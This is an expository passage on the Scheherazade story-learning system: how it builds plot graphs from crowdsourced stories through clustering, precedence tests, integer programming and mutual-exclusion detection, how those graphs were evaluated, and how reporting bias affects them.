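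The more important difference is what an arrow means. In the safe example, the author knows that the player can't open a safe without finding it. Scheherazade bases its arrows on the order in which workers mention events, and only assumes that the earlier event is required for the later one.

### What a plot graph leaves out

A plot graph therefore doesn't contain causes. Li left them out because they are hard for a program to identify. Some story generators store causes by listing the conditions that each event requires and the conditions that it brings about. In such a system, discovering the safe brings about the condition that the player knows where it is, and opening the safe requires that condition. Roberts and Hansen show how to turn a simple set of such events into a plot graph by drawing an arrow wherever one event brings about what another requires. When they convert a plot graph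 back into events, they can only invent a placeholder for each arrow, because the graph doesn't record what the condition was.

The graph also leaves out people's goals and reasons. Schank and Abelson's restaurant script included a hungry customer at the start and a satisfied one at the end, but the pharmacy graph doesn't include an illness. Li explains that the pharmacist asks for the prescription to find out whether the customer has one, and that the customer wants a receipt in case they need to return the medicine, but the graph includes neither reason.

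Li argues for leaving out people's reasons. Working them out in every situation is slow, and some conventions can't be derived from reasons. People may shake hands or bow because of conditions, such as those of hygiene, that no longer apply, so a program has to learn the convention itself. This is a good reason to store scripts, but a program that has only the script can't tell when an exception makes sense. For example, it can't conclude that a customer who will never return the medicine could leave without the receipt.

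The graph also can't distinguish events that happen at the same moment from events that happen one after the other in either order, because every story Scheherazade learns from tells events in sequence. Li's example of the first is a couple lying in bed when the man's wife opens the door, and his example of the second is a customer who can pay before or after the cashier hands over the food. Scheherazade also can't learn that an event happens more than once, such as a waiter coming back to the table.

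A plot graph does not mark events as good or bad, which limits what a program can learn from it about how people should behave. Plot graphs store pulling a gun on a bank teller in the same way as presenting a prescription, and each of the million sequences the bank robbery graph allows describes a crime.

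## How Scheherazade learns a plot graph from about sixty stories

Scheherazade starts with a set of stories and no list of the actions that can occur in them. It first groups sentences that describe the same action into events. It then identifies which events come before others, which exclude each other, and which are optional. Each stage uses the results of the previous one, so a mistake in grouping sentences can lead to a false precedence relation or a false exclusion.

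### Collecting the stories

The workers' task starts from a one-line description, such as "John and Sally went on a date at a movie theater", and asks for 10 to 20 sentences that cover the situation from beginning to end. The instructions limit the language so that a program can process it:

- Each sentence describes one action and has one verb. Workers avoid conditionals, compound sentences and direct speech, because a sentence like "John said 'pass me the salt'" has two verbs.
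- Workers use names from a cast that the researchers supply. For a fast-food restaurant, the cast includes a customer and a cashier. The program then doesn't have to work out whom "he" or "she" refers to, as Chambers and Jurafsky's program did with news articles.
- Workers write in the past tense. The software that parses the sentences can mistake a verb like "purchase" for a noun, and the past tense makes this less likely.

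Each sentence is called a step. In one bank robbery story, which has eight steps, John walks into the bank, goes up to the counter, pulls out his gun and asks Sally for the money, Sally starts to cry, and the police arrive, handcuff John and take him away. In another, which has 14 steps, John hands Sally a note and shows her a gun, she triggers a silent alarm and gives him a bag of money, and he thanks her and leaves. The two stories have no sentences in common. The program has to recognise that "John walked into the bank" and "John entered the bank" describe the same event, and it has to distinguish the two endings.

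Li paid between $0.60 and $1 for each story he accepted. He estimates that 60 to 80 stories are enough for a graph of 40 to 50 events, which puts the cost of a graph between $36 and $80. The estimate comes from experience, not from a test that varied the number of stories. In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, an earlier account of the method, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues suggested that about 40 were enough.

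The researchers still write the description and the cast by hand, which takes some knowledge of the situation. They also correct misspellings and stray pronouns, and reject stories that break too many of the rules.

### Grouping steps into events

The program relies on the assumption that people mention the important actions of a situation more often than the unimportant ones. It groups steps with similar meanings from several stories into an event. It discards steps that resemble few others as noise, such as descriptions of the surroundings and actions that only one writer thought of. When Li sorted the steps by hand, he classed as noise 23% of those in the bank robbery stories and 50% of those in the wedding proposal stories.

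To compare two steps, the program parses each one into pairs of related words. "John handed Sally a note" contains four pairs: "handed" with its subject "John", with its indirect object "Sally" and with its direct object "note", and "note" with its article "a". The program compares a pair only with pairs of the same grammatical type. It scores two pairs by averaging the similarity of their first words and the similarity of their second words.

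The program uses WordNet to measure how similar two words are. It finds the most specific category that includes both words and checks how rare that category is in ordinary text. "Burger" and "sandwich" share a fairly rare category, so they are similar, while "burger" and "car" share only a very broad one.

The program then matches the pairs of one step with those of the other in the way that gives the highest total, and takes a weighted average of the scores. Words far from the main verb tend to describe unimportant details, so they count for less:

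weight = exp(−0.2 × (d₁ + d₂ − 2))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the depths of the two pairs. A pair has a depth of 1 if it contains the main verb and 2 if it is one link further away. Suppose, with invented scores, that "handed" and "gave" have a similarity of 0.8 and identical words a similarity of 1. When the program compares "John handed Sally a note" with "John gave Sally a note", the three pairs that contain the verb each score 0.9 and have a weight of 1. The pair with the article scores 1 and has a weight of 0.67. The similarity of the two steps is therefore (3 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 1) / 3.67, or about 0.92. If the second writer had written "John gave a note to Sally", the program could not have matched the two mentions of Sally, because they would have different grammatical types. This is one reason to ask workers for simple sentences.

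Some events look the same even to a perfect comparison of words. On a date at the cinema, people wait in line for tickets and may wait in line again for popcorn, and a worker can describe both with the same sentence. The program therefore also compares how far through its story each step comes:

total similarity = grammatical similarity + λ × similarity of position

Li usually set λ between 0.15 and 0.3. If one story mentions the ticket line in the second of ten steps and another mentions the popcorn line in the fifth of ten, their positions are 20% and 50%. This difference lowers the total similarity of the two steps and helps keep them apart. Position is most useful when a situation has a fairly fixed order, because otherwise the same action can come early in one story and late in another.

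The program then groups the steps with OPTICS, a standard clustering algorithm. OPTICS treats steps as points, with similar steps close together, and looks for places where the points are dense. The researchers only have to set the smallest number of steps that can form an event, which was four for one of the bank robbery graphs. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates a core distance for each step, which is the radius of the smallest circle around it that contains enough neighbours to form an event.
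2. It starts at any step and repeatedly moves to the unvisited step that is easiest to reach. The distance for reaching step o from step p is either p's core distance or the distance between o and p, whichever is larger.
3. It records these distances in the order in which it visited the steps.

Within a dense group, the next step is always close, so the recorded distances stay low. The distance to another group or an isolated step is larger. In a bar chart of the distances, events appear as valleys and noise appears as high bars. With only a few dozen stories, the chart is too jagged for the original valley-finding method, so Li's program divides it into smaller and smaller valleys. It counts each of the smallest valleys as an event if the valley is deep enough and has a fairly flat floor.

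An earlier version of the method used k-medoids, an algorithm that divides the steps into a fixed number of groups, so the program had to try several numbers. It kept steps from the same story in separate events and grouped all steps from different stories that had the same verb and nouns. The rule about matching words would put identical sentences about the ticket line and the popcorn line into one event, wherever they appeared in their stories. OPTICS doesn't need the number of events in advance and can leave steps out of every group. Li also tried a statistical model in which each event is a probability distribution over phrases, but OPTICS did better in most situations.

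If the program groups a few steps into the wrong events, it adds false observations about the order of events, but the later tests usually filter these out. Merging two events is more serious. If the program merges the two waits in line, the merged event seems to come both before buying tickets and after entering the cinema, and the arrows can form a loop in which every link has strong support. Li and colleagues suggest splitting the most varied event in such a loop. The opposite error, dividing one event into two, can make a generated story include the same action twice.

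Li proposes that other workers correct the groups by removing steps that don't fit, choosing one sentence to summarise each group, and putting the removed steps back where they belong. Another research team spent $110 on a similar procedure for one script, which is more than the stories cost. Li's team had not yet built this stage, so they corrected the groups by hand before learning the published plot graphs for the bank robbery and the date at the cinema. These graphs show how well the remaining stages work when the events are correct, but not what the whole program would produce without help.

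### Finding the order of events

For every pair of events, the program counts the stories that mention both and how many of them put each event first. This works only if workers tell their stories in chronological order. If the order of two events didn't matter, each story would be like the toss of a fair coin, so the program checks whether the majority is larger than coin tosses would normally produce. For n stories that mention both events, of which k put event a first, Li's thesis gives this formula:

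confidence(a before b) = [C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k − 1)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. The result is almost exactly the probability of getting fewer than k heads in n tosses. A standard test would also include the case of no heads, but for ten stories this adds only 1/1024.

The formula that Li and colleagues printed in 2012 is slightly different, because its sum runs up to k instead of k − 1. These are the results for ten stories that mention both events:

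| Stories with a first | 2012 formula | Thesis formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The program accepts a precedence relation if its confidence exceeds a threshold, usually about 0.7. Six stories out of ten are enough with the 2012 formula, but the thesis formula requires seven.

The thesis version is correct. Its confidences for "a before b" and "b before a" always add up to less than 1, so they can't both exceed 0.5. Li and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a threshold above 0.5 makes it impossible to accept both orders, but their formula at the time doesn't guarantee this. If the ten stories split evenly, it gives both orders a confidence of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.6 would accept both.

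The test measures how strong the evidence for a majority is, not how large the majority is. If 60% of the stories put event a first, the confidence is 0.62 with 10 stories and about 0.90 with 50. With 50, the program adds an arrow, and the graph forbids an order that 20 of the writers used. Even if all the stories agree, the confidence is only 0.5 with two stories and 0.75 with three. Events that few people mention therefore often have no accepted relations and drop out of the graph. This removes oddities, such as Sally slapping John on their date, but it can also remove steps that most writers leave unstated and the customs of a minority.

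### Restoring missing links

Li found that no single threshold suits a whole graph. A low threshold accepts orders that arose by accident, while a high one rejects real ones, and different parts of the same graph may need different values. His solution, which he calls smart thresholding, is to start with a high threshold and then restore some of the rejected links. To choose which ones, the program compares two distances for each pair of events:

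- The graph distance, D_G(a, b), is the number of arrows on the shortest path from a to b. It is 0 if the graph doesn't order the two events.
- The story distance, D_N(a, b), is the average number of steps from a to b in the stories that mention both.

If the graph describes the stories well, the two distances should be similar. The graph error is the average of their squared differences:

error = average of (D_G(a, b) − D_N(a, b))²

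The average covers pairs in which b comes after a in the graph and pairs that the graph leaves unordered.

Suppose a graph of a fast-food restaurant has an arrow from getting the food to eating it. Customers clear away their trash on average two steps after getting the food, but so few stories mention this that the program has accepted no arrow between clearing the trash and either of the other two events. The graph distance from getting the food to clearing the trash is therefore 0, while the story distance is 2, so this pair adds 4 to the sum of squares. The program looks for an event one arrow after getting the food and finds eating. An arrow from eating to clearing the trash would make the graph distance 2 and the pair's contribution 0. The program adds the arrow if it creates no loop and reduces the error of the whole graph.

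The program starts with the pairs whose story distance exceeds their graph distance by the most. The procedure printed in the thesis draws the new arrow from the first event to the intermediate one, here from getting the food to eating it. This must be a mistake, because a path between those two already exists, and the arrow runs from the intermediate event to the last one in both the accompanying explanation and the 2012 paper.

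Li and colleagues tried this on two situations with 32 combinations of settings. It reduced the error by an average of 21% for the fast-food restaurant and 7.5% for the date at the cinema. The error can't always reach zero because some customers choose their food before they wait in line and others while they wait, so no fixed path matches every story.

Li also reports that in some situations, adding every rejected link that doesn't create a loop produces a more sensible graph, even when the error rises. He attributes this to factors the error measure doesn't capture. One likely problem is that the measure uses the shortest path between events. If arrows lead from a to c both directly and through b, the shortest path has one arrow. But b normally has to happen between a and c, so the graph distance is too small.

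### Choosing all the links at once

Smart thresholding can also produce loops. The test rules out accepting both a before b and b before a, but it can still accept a before b, b before c and c before a, because different stories may mention each pair. Raising the threshold until the loop disappears would also remove good links elsewhere in the graph. In 2012, Li and colleagues removed the weakest link of a simple loop and relied on a high threshold to prevent more complicated ones.

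Li's thesis adds a method that chooses all the links together by integer programming, a way of finding the best solution when the unknowns are whole numbers. Each event receives a level of 1 or more. For each possible link from a to b, the unknown x(a, b) is 1 if the program accepts the link and 0 if it rejects it. The program finds the values that make this sum as large as possible:

sum of x(a, b) × [log confidence(a, b) − log threshold]

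For every pair, the levels must also satisfy this condition:

level(b) − x(a, b) × level(a) ≥ 1

If the program accepts the link, b must be at least one level above a. If it rejects the link, the condition only requires b's level to be at least 1, which is always true. Accepted links cannot form a loop from a to b to c and back to a, because a would have to be on a higher level than itself.

Subtracting the logarithm of the threshold gives a positive value to every link whose confidence is above the threshold, so the program keeps as many of these links as it can and prefers the stronger ones. Li usually set the threshold at 0.5. Suppose that 8 out of 10 stories put a before b, 7 out of 10 put b before c, and 6 out of 10 put c before a. The thesis formula gives confidences of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.62, so the links have values of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.22 in natural logarithms. The three links form a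 cycle, so the program has to drop one, and it drops the last because that link has the lowest value. Integer programs of this kind are NP-hard in general, but all of Li's situations have fewer than 60 events, and a commercial solver took less than a second for each.

Integer programming keeps more precedence relations than smart thresholding, so its graphs allow fewer event sequences. In the cinema graph from smart thresholding, the couple can drink their soda at any time, while integer programming restricts this to a narrower part of the evening. The extra links prevent some absurd stories but also rule out some reasonable ones. Li finds integer programming more useful when there is little data. With enough stories, it can keep incorrect links whose confidence is only slightly above the low threshold.

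Neither method can make up for missing data about how a situation starts or ends. Some workers begin the date at home and others at the cinema, so fewer stories describe the earliest events. In *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues (2015) used integer programming to learn the graph for a game about the date. In their graph, John can meet Sally at the cinema and then have to drive to her house before the story continues.

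### Finding mutual exclusions

Before the group added this stage, a single run of its fast-food graph could include both driving up to the window and sitting down inside. To find mutual exclusions, the program uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one event appears in a story helps predict whether another does. Like the PMI score that Chambers and Jurafsky used for news articles, it compares observed frequencies with those expected by chance, but it also counts the stories that leave out one or both events.

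The two events can occur in four combinations, and each combination contributes

C = p(combination) × log [ p(combination) / (probability expected by chance) ]

The expected probability is the one that would apply if the two events were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 pharmacy stories include 30 in which the customer pays by card, 24 in which the customer pays cash, none that mention both and 6 that mention neither:

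| Combination | Stories | Probability | Expected by chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card but not cash | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Cash but not card | 24 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.277 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | −0.110 |

The contributions add up to about 0.42 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is far above the 0.05 threshold the group used for the bank robbery.

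But mutual information is also high when two events nearly always occur together. Suppose that 28 of the 60 stories mention both swiping a card and signing a slip, 28 mention neither, 2 mention only the card and 2 mention only the slip. The mutual information is 0.45, slightly more than for card and cash. To tell the two cases apart, the program also sums just the terms for stories that mention only one of the two events. For card and cash, this sum is 0.255 + 0.277 = 0.53. For card and slip, it is −0.13, because stories that mention only one of them are rarer than chance predicts. The program records a mutual exclusion only if this sum is positive and the mutual information exceeds the threshold.

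The threshold makes it hard to detect exclusions between uncommon events. If two events each occur in 12 of 60 stories and never together, they score 0.0505 and barely pass the threshold. If each occurs in only 6 stories, they score 0.011 and fail, even though no story mentions both. Some of these missing exclusions do no harm, because the story generator removes any event that has lost all its parents. Choosing the gun removes the note and then Sally's reading of it, so the graph doesn't need a separate exclusion between the gun and reading the note.

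The method can also mark events as mutually exclusive when they could occur together. In one bank robbery graph, "John demands money" excludes "Sally gives John bag", although a robber could demand money and then receive a bag. The program only counts which events appear in the same stories, so it can't distinguish incompatible events from events that writers tend not to mention together.

### Finding optional and conditional events

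The last stage looks for pairs like meeting at the cinema and going home, where the precedence relation and the mutual exclusion together would make the later event impossible. The program makes event a optional and event b conditional only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Event a comes before event b, either directly or through other events.
2. Events a and b exclude each other.
3. No other event c excludes a and has a clear path to b that avoids a.

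A clear path is a series of arrows on which no two events exclude each other, unless the earlier of the two is already optional.

The third condition keeps the program from making events optional unnecessarily. Suppose John can either meet Sally at the cinema or pick her up at home, but not both. An arrow leads from each event to going home, but meeting at the cinema excludes going home. The program doesn't need to make the meeting optional, because the couple can still go home if John picks Sally up.

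The path has to be clear because otherwise it might only appear to offer an alternative. For example, the path from picking Sally up to going home might run through two events that exclude each other, such as leaving on foot and getting into the car. No run could include both, so picking Sally up would not give the couple a way home. Without the requirement for a clear path, the program would still make the meeting optional.

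The program finds the paths using a table with a row and a column for each event and a 1 wherever an arrow leads from one event to another. Multiplying the table by itself shows which events are connected by paths of two arrows, multiplying the result by the original table shows paths of three arrows, and so on. A plot graph has no loops, so in a graph with n events no path has more than n − 1 arrows, and the program can stop there.

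In the first version of this stage, Li and colleagues made both events optional, so a story could leave out both. The thesis instead makes the later event conditional, so that the events after it can still require it. Li notes that his three conditions guarantee that every event can happen but are stricter than necessary, so the program may mark some events as optional even when the graph would work without this.

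## How accurate the learned plot graphs are

Li's group tested Scheherazade one stage at a time. The researchers compared the program's events with events they had sorted by hand, asked workers which of two events normally comes first, and had people correct stories generated from a finished graph. Later studies tested the graphs in a game and in a program that answers questions about stories.

### Grouping steps into events

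The group scored the program's events by counting links, where joining ten steps into one event takes nine links. Recall is the share of the links in the hand-sorted events that the program keeps. Precision is the share of the links in the program's own groups that are correct. Suppose the program puts seven of the ten steps in one group and discards the other three as noise. It keeps six of the nine links, so its recall is 0.67, and all six of its links are correct, so its precision is 1. The F1 score combines the two:

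F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 0.8. In 2012, Li and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.77 for the fast-food restaurant and 0.69 for the date at the cinema. When the program ignored each step's position in its story, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.63.

Li repeated the test for nine situations in his thesis, with ten more stories about the date:

| Situation | Stories | Steps that are noise | Precision | Recall | F1 |
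|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Date at the cinema | 78 | 21% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Bank robbery | 60 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Pharmacy | 69 | 17% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Airport | 61 | 27% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Discovering an affair | 79 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pumping gas | 59 | 7% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
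| Making coffee | 36 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Precision is higher than recall in every row, so the program leaves steps out more often than it puts them in the wrong event. Li argues that precision matters more for this task. He attributes the poor results for coffee and the wedding proposal to noise and a small number of stories, but neither explanation fits the whole table. The gas collection has 59 stories and little noise, yet it scores below the proposal. The fast-food collection is the smallest and scores highest. Its stories are also the shortest, at about seven steps each, and cover only 21 events. The gas stories cover 41 events, 12 of which each account for less than 1% of the steps, so the program has only a few sentences from which to recognise each of those 12.

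Precision also hardly falls when the program merges two events, the error that does the most damage to the order. For two events of ten steps each, 18 of the 19 links in the merged group are still correct, so precision is 0.95 and recall is 1. Li therefore also reported purity, the share of steps that belong to the main event in their group, which is only 0.5 for this merged group. Purity ranged from 0.57 for pumping gas to 0.84 for the fast-food restaurant. In a preliminary trial, workers corrected the bank robbery groups and raised their purity from 0.72 to about 0.90, which Li considers close to the level of agreement between people. If so, a second person sorting the steps would also have disagreed with the standard about some of them.

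### The order of events

Li and colleagues tested the precedence relations in their graph of the date at the cinema. They had learned this graph from hand-corrected events, so the grouping errors in the table above do not affect the test.

The researchers took 30 pairs of events that the graph joined with an arrow and 29 pairs that it left unordered. They recruited 144 workers and showed each of them seven pairs, two of which were invented pairs with an obvious order. They discarded all answers from any worker who got either of these wrong. For each pair, the workers said which event was more likely to come first or that they couldn't tell. With three possible answers, guessing would agree with the graph a third of the time.

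The workers agreed with the graph on 70% of the linked pairs but only 28% of the unordered ones. The second figure may be low because the program missed arrows. It may also be low because the researchers asked which order was more likely, although an unordered pair allows both. A worker who thinks that couples usually buy popcorn before soda, but sometimes do the reverse, would choose popcorn first, and the researchers would count this as disagreement with the graph.

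The 17 pairs on which every worker gave the same answer help a little. The graph was right about all 12 that it linked, but it matched the workers' answer on only one of the five it left unordered. For the other four, every worker chose the same order, so the graph is probably missing arrows there. Five pairs are too few to show how common the problem is. It would have been better to ask the workers whether the less usual order could happen at all.

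Li and colleagues suspected that the graph was weakest at its start and end, because workers begin and finish their stories at different points. When they removed the pairs involving the earliest and latest events, agreement rose from 28% to 33% on the unordered pairs but fell from 70% to 60% on the linked pairs. Sparse data at the start and end therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

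In his thesis, Li used the same answers to compare his two ways of choosing arrows: smart thresholding, which produced the first graph, and integer programming. With integer programming, agreement stayed at 70% for linked pairs and rose from 28% to 34% for unordered pairs. Li reports overall agreement of 53% for smart thresholding and 57% for integer programming. The 53% is hard to reconcile with its parts, since 70% of 30 pairs and 28% of 29 pairs come to 49% of the total. Depending on which figures are used, the two methods differ by about two to five pairs out of 59, in a single situation that Li describes as mostly linear.

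The graphs give some further reason to prefer integer programming for the date. Smart thresholding puts the couple's conversation after they stand up at the end of the film, while integer programming lets them talk during most of the film and puts parking the car in the right place.

Li concludes that accuracy is in the high 80s to low 90s (%) when people agree. This is correct for integer programming, but only for the 29% of event pairs on which the workers were unanimous. He did not ask workers about mutual exclusions or optional events, because he thought their meaning would be unclear out of context. He tested those parts of the graph only indirectly, through the stories it generates.

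### Correcting generated stories

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, published by Li's group in 2013, reports this test, which measured how many changes a story needs before people find it coherent. The paper concluded that the program's stories were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people.

The researchers had 360 judges edit the 60 bank robbery stories that workers had written and 100 unselected stories that Scheherazade generated at random from its robbery graph. One judge edited each human story and three edited each generated one. Judges saw the story as a list of sentences and could delete sentences, drag them to new positions, and write up to three new ones, but couldn't choose where the new ones went. The researchers had added one obviously wrong sentence to each story and accepted a judge's work only if the judge deleted it.

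Li's thesis adds a third group of 30 stories, made by picking events from the graph at random and ignoring all its rules. Another 90 judges edited these. The table shows the average number of changes per story:

| | Human stories | Generated stories | Random stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences before editing | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Sentences added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Sentences deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
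| Sentences moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |
| Moves per sentence of the story | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The claim that generated stories are comparable in quality to human ones holds for additions, where the difference is not statistically significant. But additions are a weak measure, because the random stories made little sense and yet did not differ significantly from the human ones either once Li adjusted for length. Judges could easily drag or delete a sentence but had to type a new one, and a random story with 23 events probably already contained most of the events they wanted.

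Judges deleted significantly more sentences from generated stories than from human ones, but the difference disappears after adjusting for length. Nearly two thirds of the deletions from generated stories involved two events, waiting in line and opening the door, which people may find too obvious to mention. Without these two events, deletions average 0.27 for generated stories and 0.28 for human ones. This comparison favours the program, because Li chose which events to exclude after seeing the results.

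The claim fails for moves. Judges moved more than eight times as many sentences in generated stories as in human ones, and about five times as many after adjusting for length. Li considers moves the most sensitive of the three measures, and the results for random stories support this, since moves separate them from human stories much more clearly than additions do. The generated stories needed only a third as many moves as the random ones, so the graph captures a good deal about order, but not enough to match people who simply wrote down a robbery from beginning to end.

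About 32% of the moves led to an order the graph allows. In these cases, the program may have missed an arrow, or the judge may have preferred a different order. The remaining moves led to an order the graph forbids, which suggests some arrows are too strict. For example, the graph allows Sally to press the alarm only in the second half of the story. Other moves don't point to a clear error. For instance, judges consistently moved "get in car" from the end to the beginning, but a robber could get into a car at either point.

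Li also thinks that judges made more changes than necessary, because an employer on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work that looks careless. The judges of the human stories had the same incentive, so that incentive alone doesn't explain why the generated stories needed more moves.

### Playing the graphs as games

Guzdial and colleagues tested how the graphs work when a person can choose what happens. Their system, Scheherazade-IF, turns a plot graph into a text game. The player controls one character and the program controls the rest, as in the group's earlier bank robbery game. If both the player and another character can act, the program waits five seconds and then makes a move, so a player who takes too long near the end of the bank robbery may be arrested.

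The researchers compared three versions of each of two games, one about the robbery and one about the date. The first version used the learned graph. For the second, Guzdial corrected the learned graph by hand until he could no longer improve it, and then made changes that outside experts suggested. The third had random precedence relations and exclusions. All three versions used the same events, with descriptions the researchers wrote by hand. Forty people played each version, and each person played both games.

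After each game, players read through a record of what had happened and marked everything that made no sense, such as opening the bank's door after entering the bank. These are the median numbers of errors they marked:

| | Corrected graph | Learned graph | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | 3 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Date at the cinema | 3 | 10 | 18.5 |
| Date, without its first four events | 3 | 5 | 15 |

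Guzdial and colleagues expressed the learned graph's performance as a position between the other two:

position = (random − learned) / (random − corrected)

For the robbery, the position is 100%. For the date, it is (18.5 − 10) / (18.5 − 3), or 55%. They attributed the lower result to sparse data about the start of the date. Without the first four events, the position rises to 83%. To check whether this was just because there were fewer events, they removed four random events instead, repeated this ten times, and got an average of 56.5%. This is much stronger evidence that sparse beginnings are a problem than the 2012 test of event order was.

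The players' ratings followed a similar pattern. For the robbery, the learned and corrected versions did not differ significantly on understanding, enjoyment or the feeling of taking an active part. For the date, players of the learned version understood the story less well and felt less able to take part, although they didn't enjoy it significantly less.

Guzdial and colleagues describe the result as near-human authoring, but the human in their comparison only repaired the links in a learned graph. He couldn't add events, and the researchers acknowledge that a person who could might have written a much more creative game. The study therefore shows that the links in the robbery graph were about as good as a person could make them for those events. It can't show whether the events were well chosen, because all three versions used the same ones. Players also typically marked three errors in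 the corrected games, which suggests that some were looking for something to report.

### Answering questions about a story

Calculating the exact probability that a story has left out a particular event is NP-hard, so it can take a very long time for a large plot graph. Li proved this by converting 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a plot graph. This is a worst-case result, so the calculation can still be easy for small or simple graphs.

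Purdy and Riedl avoided the exact calculation by using rules of thumb. Their program matches each sentence of a story to an event in the graph, then finds the events that could have happened between each pair of matched events. Suppose a pharmacy story mentions only that a customer ordered drugs and took the receipt. In the pharmacy graph, the receipt depends on the pharmacist checking the prescription, so the program treats the check as certain. The receipt can follow either a card payment or a cash payment, but not both, so the rules would give each a probability of about 50%. The program also rules out any event that a matched event excludes.

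To test the rules, the researchers generated 2,000 stories from each of two graphs, one for a fast-food restaurant and one for a robbery. They removed some events at random and had the program rate the likelihood of the missing events as certain, high, near 50% or low. They compared these ratings with the exact results, found by generating every legal sequence. The full robbery graph has more than 30 million sequences, so they first removed six of its 34 events. The program's ratings matched the exact results 74% of the time for the restaurant and 70% for the shortened robbery.

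Purdy and Riedl report that their method was 60 to 100 times faster than generating every sequence. If the exact method can generate and store the sequences in advance, the new method is only 7 to 20 times faster for the robbery and sometimes slower for the restaurant. In their summary, they describe the loss of accuracy as not significant, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong by their own standard. They also compare the results with the 25% chance of guessing one of four answers correctly. This baseline is too low if some answers are much more common than others, because a program could do better by always giving the most common one.

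The test judges answers against the graph, so it can't show whether they are true of real restaurants or robberies. In the pharmacy example, the graph allows four sequences that include a receipt, and only one of them uses a card. The exact method therefore gives 25% for the card, which counts as low, while the rules of thumb give about 50%, which would be marked wrong. But the exact figure, like the one for taking change, depends on the number of possible event orders, not on how often customers pay by card.

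## Steps that people leave out

A program that learns from stories can learn only from the steps that writers mention. Of the 60 bank robbery stories that Scheherazade learned from, only nine mention someone opening the bank's door, although nearly every robber has to go through it. Writers tend to leave out the same steps, so collecting more stories of the same kind does not average out the omissions.

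### Reporting bias

Much research on learning from text assumes that writers mention actions about as often as people perform them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, challenged this assumption. They use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people mention them. To demonstrate it, they counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

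| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" occurs nearly four times as often as "breathed", and still more often than "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" combined. "Was late" occurs about 15 times as often as "was on time".

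Accidents allow a closer comparison because official statistics exist. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes (any event that damaged a plane) in 2006. The web text mentions motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but that mismatch can hardly explain such a large difference.

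Gordon and Van Durme explain part of the bias with the maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975, under which speakers should give listeners as much information as they need and no more. Someone who says they paid for a book does not add that they then owned it, because listeners can work that out. The rule explains why people rarely write about breathing, but not why they write so much about plane crashes. To explain that, Gordon and Van Durme add that people prefer to write about what interests their readers. Rarity alone is not enough, since a scratch on the left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy but usually matters too little to mention.

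Stories may rarely mention something because it seldom happens, or because it happens so often that nobody bothers to say so. There is no simple way to convert counts of mentions into counts of events, and programs that ignore the difference can draw false conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in the database were.

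The bias also affects which situations people write about. Wanzare and colleagues selected 504 blog posts that seemed likely to describe everyday situations and had students label the situations in them. Sixteen posts describe going on vacation, three describe taking a bath and one describes replacing a garbage bag. Asking workers for stories about a named situation solves this problem, but the workers still decide which steps to mention.

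### Four reasons for a missing step

The shorter of the two bank robbery stories that Li prints ends with John's arrest. A story like this can lack a step for several reasons:

- The event did not happen. Sally never hands over the money, and Li takes this to mean that the police caught John before he could get it.
- The event is too obvious to mention. The police arrive although nobody has called them or pressed an alarm, and readers will assume that somebody did.
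- The event falls outside the part of the situation that the writer chose to tell. This story begins as John walks into the bank, so it doesn't cover how he got there.
- The event is embarrassing or private. Nothing in this story is an obvious example, but a writer might leave out a trip to the toilet during a date.

The last reason is plausible, but neither Li nor Gordon and Van Durme tested it on everyday routines. The closest evidence is about races. In the web text, "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race", which carry no stigma, occur 22,512 times in total. Stigma may therefore explain some of the shortage of losers, but even the neutral phrases are much rarer than "won the race". Scheherazade's workers write about invented characters, which may make them less shy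 than people describing their own baths. The graph of the date at the cinema includes using the bathroom, so some writers mentioned it, but the graph can't show how many chose not to.

In all four cases, a program's only evidence is that the story contains no such sentence. When ordering two events, Scheherazade uses only the stories that mention both, so omissions leave it with less data. But when looking for mutual exclusions, it treats an event that a story doesn't mention as one that didn't happen, so omissions can produce false rules.

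### What omissions do to a plot graph

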